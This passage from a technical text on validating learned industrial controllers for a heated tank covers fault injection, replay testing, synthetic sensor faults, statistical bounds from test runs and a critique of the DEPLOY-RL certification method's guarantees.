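|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thermometer jumps to 81.2 °C | 80.0 °C |
| 15 | PID controller takes over | 79.2 °C |
| 27 | Lowest temperature | 79.0 °C |
| 75 | One hour after the switch | 79.6 °C |
| 75 to 135 | Hourly average | 79.8 °C |

The system passes the test. The liquid goes on cooling for 12 minutes after the switch because bumpless transfer starts the PID controller at the learned controller's heating level, which is too low. If the PID controller used the faulty thermometer by mistake, the liquid would settle at 78.8 °C, and the system would fail the test provided the test measures the simulated liquid's temperature.

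For the hardware test, an adjustable resistor replaces the platinum wire, and a computer sets it to match the simulated temperature. Adding 0.46 ohms produces the bias. Suppose the detector raises its alarm after ten minutes as before, but the gateway forwards messages in batches every ten minutes. The PLC may then switch only after 20 minutes, and the system fails even though the detector and controller are unchanged.

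While running alongside the plant, the software adds 1.2 °C to its own copy of the live readings. The engineers may find that the second thermometer is close to the feed inlet and reads 0.7 °C low during every start-up. The recorded data did not show this because someone had deleted the start-ups. The resulting false alarms exceed the limit, so the engineers have to move the thermometer or change the rule.

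The return to AI control also needs a test. In the simulation, engineers remove the bias without recording a repair. The thermometer readings then agree for an hour, but the system must stay on the PID controller because the table also requires a repair record.

### Why a recording cannot test a controller

If engineers add 1.2 °C to a recording of the tank at 80 °C, the controller receives 81.2 °C and lowers its heating command. The recorded temperature does not respond, so the next reading is 81.2 °C again. With the gains above, the PI controller's heating command is 12 per cent lower after an hour and 77 per cent lower after ten hours. In the real tank, the liquid would cool, the reading would return to 80 °C within about 40 minutes, and the heating would settle only slightly lower than before.

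Replay thus makes the controller look much worse than it is, and it can make a detector look much better. A check that compares the reading with the setpoint shows an error of 1.2 °C throughout the recording, but in the plant, feedback soon hides this error by bringing the reading back to the setpoint. Comparing two thermometers avoids this problem, because their difference is 1.2 °C in both replay and the plant.

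*Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) describes a partial way around this. In its "advisor mode", a controller recommends an action at each step of a recorded production batch, and its own process model predicts the result. The next step then starts from the recorded state again. The paper presents this as an advantage because every state really occurred. However, the controller uses the same model to choose and evaluate the action, so an error in the model can make a bad action look good. Restarting from the recorded state also prevents small mistakes from building up, so the test cannot show their combined effect.

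Statistical methods can estimate a new controller's performance from old data by giving more weight to recorded actions that the new controller would also have chosen. Bloor and colleagues explain that this usually fails in process plants because most industrial controllers are deterministic, so the record contains only one action for each situation. If the old controller set the heating to 60.0 per cent and the new one would choose 60.4, the recorded action gets a weight of zero. The method also requires that the plant has not changed since the recording.

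Replay is more useful for comparing estimators, which process readings but do not act on the plant directly. Raghavan and Singh (2026), in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, tested six estimators on a simulated wheeled robot under 24 combinations of noise, bias and sensor outages. The rankings in replay agreed well with those obtained when each estimator steered the robot (a rank correlation of 0.92), but the best estimator differed in five of the 24 conditions. Replay also distorted the size of the differences. Under normal conditions, one learned estimator had twice the error of a Kalman filter in replay, but when it steered the robot, the robot strayed more than three times as far from its path as it did with the filter.

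Replay worked much better than a test in which the estimators predicted 20 steps without new position measurements. In 18 of the 24 conditions, a different estimator performed best in that test. For the tank, engineers should therefore test an estimator with readings at the intervals expected in operation, including realistic gaps.

### Synthetic faults and real ones

All these stages depend on how well the injected faults resemble real ones. Attarha and Förster (2024), in *Sensing the Unknowns*, trained fault detectors on synthetic faults and tested them on real ones. They used inexpensive sensors for humidity, temperature and carbon dioxide that had aged, overheated or become dirty. A single ageing mechanism often changed a reading in several ways at once, so they also combined three faults in one formula:

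reading = gain × true value + bias + noise

The next table shows the accuracy of a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. The last row shows its accuracy when trained on real faults.

| Faults in the training data | Humidity, degraded sensor | Humidity, dirty sensor | Temperature, aged sensor | CO2, overheated sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 70 % | 79 % | 39 % | 81 % |
| Drift | 61 % | 44 % | 62 % | 63 % |
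| Gain | 79 % | 78 % | 61 % | 88 % |
| Gain, bias and noise | 84 % | 83 % | 66 % | 89 % |
| Real faults | 85 % | 85 % | 63 % | 89 % |

Detectors trained with the combined formula did nearly as well as those trained on real data, or better, while those trained on bias or drift alone did much worse. In the first three columns, the detector trained on drift has identical accuracy and precision, which means that it put every reading in the same class and had learned nothing useful about real faults.

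The evidence for this particular formula is weaker than the table suggests. Attarha and Förster tried different fault sizes and report the best result for each fault type, and a formula with three adjustable numbers is more likely to fit well by chance. When the detector was a convolutional network, the combination was never the most accurate. The study also used only a few sensors. Its temperature sensor has a specified accuracy of ±2 °C, so an error of 1.2 °C counted as healthy.

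For the tank, the finding that real faults are mixtures matters more than the exact formula. Engineers can get realistic mixtures by keeping the sensors they replace. If a technician puts an old thermometer in a bath next to a new one and varies the temperature, the difference between their readings contains the old one's bias, gain error, noise and lag. Engineers can then inject that recorded difference instead of a constant 1.2 °C.

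### Dropped and swapped readings

Faults in the data connection need their own tests. In *Towards a Unified and Robust Data-Driven Approach*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg with an industrial partner, Benedick (2022) injected two such faults into public sensor data. One removed readings, and the other swapped readings up to ten positions apart, which can happen when a network protocol does not preserve message order and the receiver adds the timestamps. The faults affected up to 20 per cent of the readings. The models had to classify whole curves, and Benedick tested only the 53 that had reached about 90 per cent accuracy on clean data.

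Dropped readings did little harm, but the software had replaced each one with the average of its neighbours, which a live system can't do for the newest reading. Swapped readings were more damaging. Two convolutional networks, ResNet and FCN, lost about 10 per cent of their accuracy on average when 5 per cent of the readings moved by a few positions, and about 30 per cent in the worst case. A simple neural network, the multilayer perceptron, lost only about 3 per cent in its worst case.

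A plant could skip such tests if it could predict the outcome from the data. Benedick trained decision trees to do this from characteristics such as the length and similarity of the curves. He then tried them on new data from a model factory in which a light sensor sorted coloured parts. For all five types of neural network, the trees were right in fewer than half the cases about whether swapping would harm the model, which is worse than chance. The multilayer perceptron now lost about 12 per cent, while ResNet lost about 1 per cent. A model's good results on other data are therefore a poor reason to skip the test.

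Random injection can also miss weaknesses. A further experiment used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most successful attempts, to search for swaps that were as small and as harmful as possible. Random swapping had left ten models unaffected, but the swaps found by the search left only four unaffected.

### What 300 passed runs prove

Suppose the tank's system passes the thermometer test 300 times without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5 per cent when p is 0.00994, so with 95 per cent confidence the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. When no run fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so showing a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 runs. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

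In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give the same figure of 300 runs for 95 per cent confidence, and 460 for 99 per cent. They stress that the calculation is valid only if the runs are independent, each run starts from a defined state, and the test detects every failure. Repeating one recorded afternoon 300 times with the same seed therefore counts as one run. Starting from a defined state means clearing the controller's integral term and the model's input window before each run.

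The hardest condition to meet is that faults in operation follow the same distribution as faults in the test. If all 300 runs used biases between 1 and 2 °C, the result does not apply to a bias of 0.6 °C. If 200 runs tested the thermometer and 100 tested gaps in the level readings, the bound for gaps alone is about 3 per cent.

A distribution can also leave out something nobody thought of. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

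Any change to the software restarts the count of test runs, because the earlier runs tested a different system. Repeating the runs is quick in simulation but slow on hardware. If each hardware run takes three hours, 300 runs take more than five weeks of continuous testing. The bound on the false alarm rate depends on observation time. Three months of running alongside the plant without a false alarm support an upper bound of about one a month, which is just enough to meet the limit added to the thermometer entry.

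### Combined faults

Suppose the control thermometer reads 0.65 °C high. This fault alone triggers the comparison alarm. But if the second thermometer also reads 0.2 °C high, the difference is only 0.45 °C and no alarm sounds. The liquid then stays 0.65 °C too cold, outside the permitted 0.5 °C, although the system handles either fault correctly by itself.

Testing all combinations of faults soon becomes impossible. With 20 faults at five severities each, there are 100 single cases, 4,750 pairs and 142,500 triples. Testing every pair 300 times takes about 1.4 million runs. At one second each, the simulations would take 16 days, while hardware tests of three hours each would take almost 500 years.

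Results for single faults are not a reliable substitute for tests of combined faults. Raghavan and Singh trained some of their estimators on longer sensor outages. With one estimator, this training reduced the average distance from the path from 1.72 to 1.06 metres under a combination of degraded sensors, but it did not consistently help when an outage was the only fault.

Engineers can instead draw combinations at random, in proportion to how often they expect each one to occur. After 300 runs without a failure, the 1 per cent bound applies to the whole mixture. But a combination that makes up one in 1,000 cases has a 74 per cent chance of never appearing in those runs. A targeted search like Benedick's is better at finding such combinations, but its runs do not count towards the bound because it selects them for their likelihood of failure.

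### DEPLOY-RL's contract and search

A method that combines a targeted search with a statistical bound comes from Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*. It decides whether a trained controller, or policy, may go into operation. The decision rests on a "deployment contract" with four parts:

- a distribution of operating conditions, 70 per cent normal and 30 per cent under stress
- the highest acceptable failure rate, ε = 5 per cent
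- the permitted error of the decision procedure, α = 10 per cent
- a fallback controller

The policy's score in each simulated scenario is 1 minus a penalty. The penalty is weighted 50 per cent on how often the policy breaks the process limits, 30 per cent on its worst outcomes and 20 per cent on its recovery time. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure.

The search looks for the boundary where the score crosses 0.8. After 50 initial simulations, a Gaussian process estimates the score μ and its uncertainty σ for conditions not yet tested. The software then simulates the condition with the highest value of

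−|μ − 0.8| + β · σ + γ · w

The first term favours conditions near the boundary and the second favours uncertain ones. The weight w is high for conditions that are common under the contract. An example for the tank, with invented numbers, β = 2 and γ = 0.5, leaves out the paper's rescaling of the terms:

| Thermometer bias | μ | σ | w | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
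| 1.1 °C | 0.82 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 5.0 °C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.45 |

The software simulates the 1.1 °C bias next because it is still unclear whether the policy can handle that bias. The contract weight w can also move the search away from the boundary. If w were 2 for the smallest bias, that bias's value would rise to 0.84 and the software would test it first, even though it is harmless.

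### The conformal bound and the three verdicts

A neural network, the certifier, uses the search results to predict a risk p̂ between 0 and 1. Jang and colleagues use conformal prediction to find out how far this prediction can be trusted. The method measures a model's errors on known cases and derives a safety margin from them. The known cases here are about 500 other policies, each counted as unsafe if it fails in more than 5 per cent of fresh scenarios drawn from the contract.

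A safe policy gets an error of 0 and an unsafe one gets 1 − p̂, so the error is large when the certifier underestimated the danger. The software sorts the 500 errors and takes the 451st smallest as the margin q. With q = 0.03, the rule works as follows:

| Predicted risk p̂ | p̂ + q | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | Deploy, because the sum is at most 0.05 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | Abstain and use the fallback |
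| 0.20 | 0.23 | Do not deploy, because p̂ alone exceeds 0.05 |

This works only if the margin q is very small, because above 0.05 the rule cannot deploy any policy, even one with a predicted risk of zero. If 100 of the 500 known policies are unsafe, q is at most 0.05 only if the certifier gave at least 51 of those 100 a risk of 0.95 or more. If it accurately estimated failure rates, a policy that fails in 20 per cent of scenarios would get only 0.20. The certifier therefore has to predict whether a policy is unsafe rather than how often it fails. The paper does not report the value of q.

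### Results in two simulations

Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of a paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process. They define the false-go rate as the share of deployed policies that fail. Coverage is the share of policies that receive a definite verdict of "deploy" or "do not deploy", so a coverage of 88.6 per cent can include policies that were not deployed.

| Method | False-go rate | Coverage | False-go rate at 85 % coverage | Simulations per search |
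|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4 % | 88.6 % | 4.8 % | 152 |
| Deep ensemble | 8.6 % | 79.8 % | 8.2 % | 320 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 9.2 % | 81.4 % | 8.8 % | 280 |
| Straddle search | – | – | 7.2 % | 185 |

In the main comparison, DEPLOY-RL has a false-go rate of 4.4 per cent, about half the best alternative's 8.6 per cent. That comparison leaves out the straddle search, which also looks for uncertain conditions near the boundary but does not use the contract weight. At equal coverage, the straddle search is the strongest alternative. Against it, DEPLOY-RL's advantage shrinks to a third, and the saving in simulations falls from about half to 18 per cent. On the Tennessee Eastman process alone, DEPLOY-RL's false-go rate is 5.1 per cent.

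No policy controlled a real plant. The stress conditions for the paper mill were noise, delay and drift, and those for the Tennessee Eastman process were noise, sticking valves and its built-in disturbances. Neither set included gaps or stuck sensors, two of the three entries in the tank's table. An average over a contract can also hide repeated failure on one type of fault. If thermometer bias made up 3 per cent of the scenarios, a policy that failed in every scenario with that bias could still stay below the limit of 5 per cent. With the fault-reaction table, however, the system must pass each entry.

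### What the 10 per cent guarantee covers

The paper's abstract promises a guarantee on the false-go rate, but the theorem bounds a different quantity:

P(policy is deployed and unsafe) ≤ 10 per cent

The theorem limits the share of all submitted policies that are both deployed and unsafe, whereas the false-go rate is the share of deployed policies that are unsafe. Out of 100 submitted policies, the theorem allows an average of ten to be both deployed and unsafe. If the rule deploys 60, one in six of those may be unsafe, and if it deploys only 20, half may be. When fewer than 10 per cent of the submitted policies are unsafe, a rule that deploys everything also satisfies the theorem.

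The measured 4.4 per cent is compatible with the theorem, since the share of all policies that are both deployed and unsafe can only be smaller. But the theorem does not guarantee that figure. An operator about to switch on a controller needs to know how often deployed controllers are unsafe, and the paper's only evidence on that is its simulation results.

The proof is short. A deployed policy has a predicted risk of at most 0.05, so if it is unsafe, its error is at least 0.95 and therefore above q. If the new policy is exchangeable with the 500 known ones, meaning that it could just as well have been any of them, the probability that its error exceeds q is at most 10 per cent.

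Exchangeability is hard to ensure in practice. The 500 policies came from 18 combinations of training settings, each repeated with 28 random seeds. Jang and colleagues call the exchangeability assumption a practical approximation. It is reasonable for a new policy trained with one of the same 18 combinations. For a policy with different settings, the pool contains 18 examples of how settings affect the result rather than 500.

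The operating conditions must also match the contract. When they shifted by 10 per cent, the false-go rate rose to 7.2 per cent, and at 30 per cent it reached 19.4 per cent. Regular recalibration reduced the rate at the 30 per cent shift to 9.2 per cent, but someone has to notice the shift and label new cases.

Jang and colleagues also name selection bias as a violation of the assumption, and engineers routinely select among candidates. If a plant trains 20 controllers and submits only the one with the lowest simulated energy use, the theorem no longer applies. That controller may have saved energy by running closer to the limits than the policies used for calibration.
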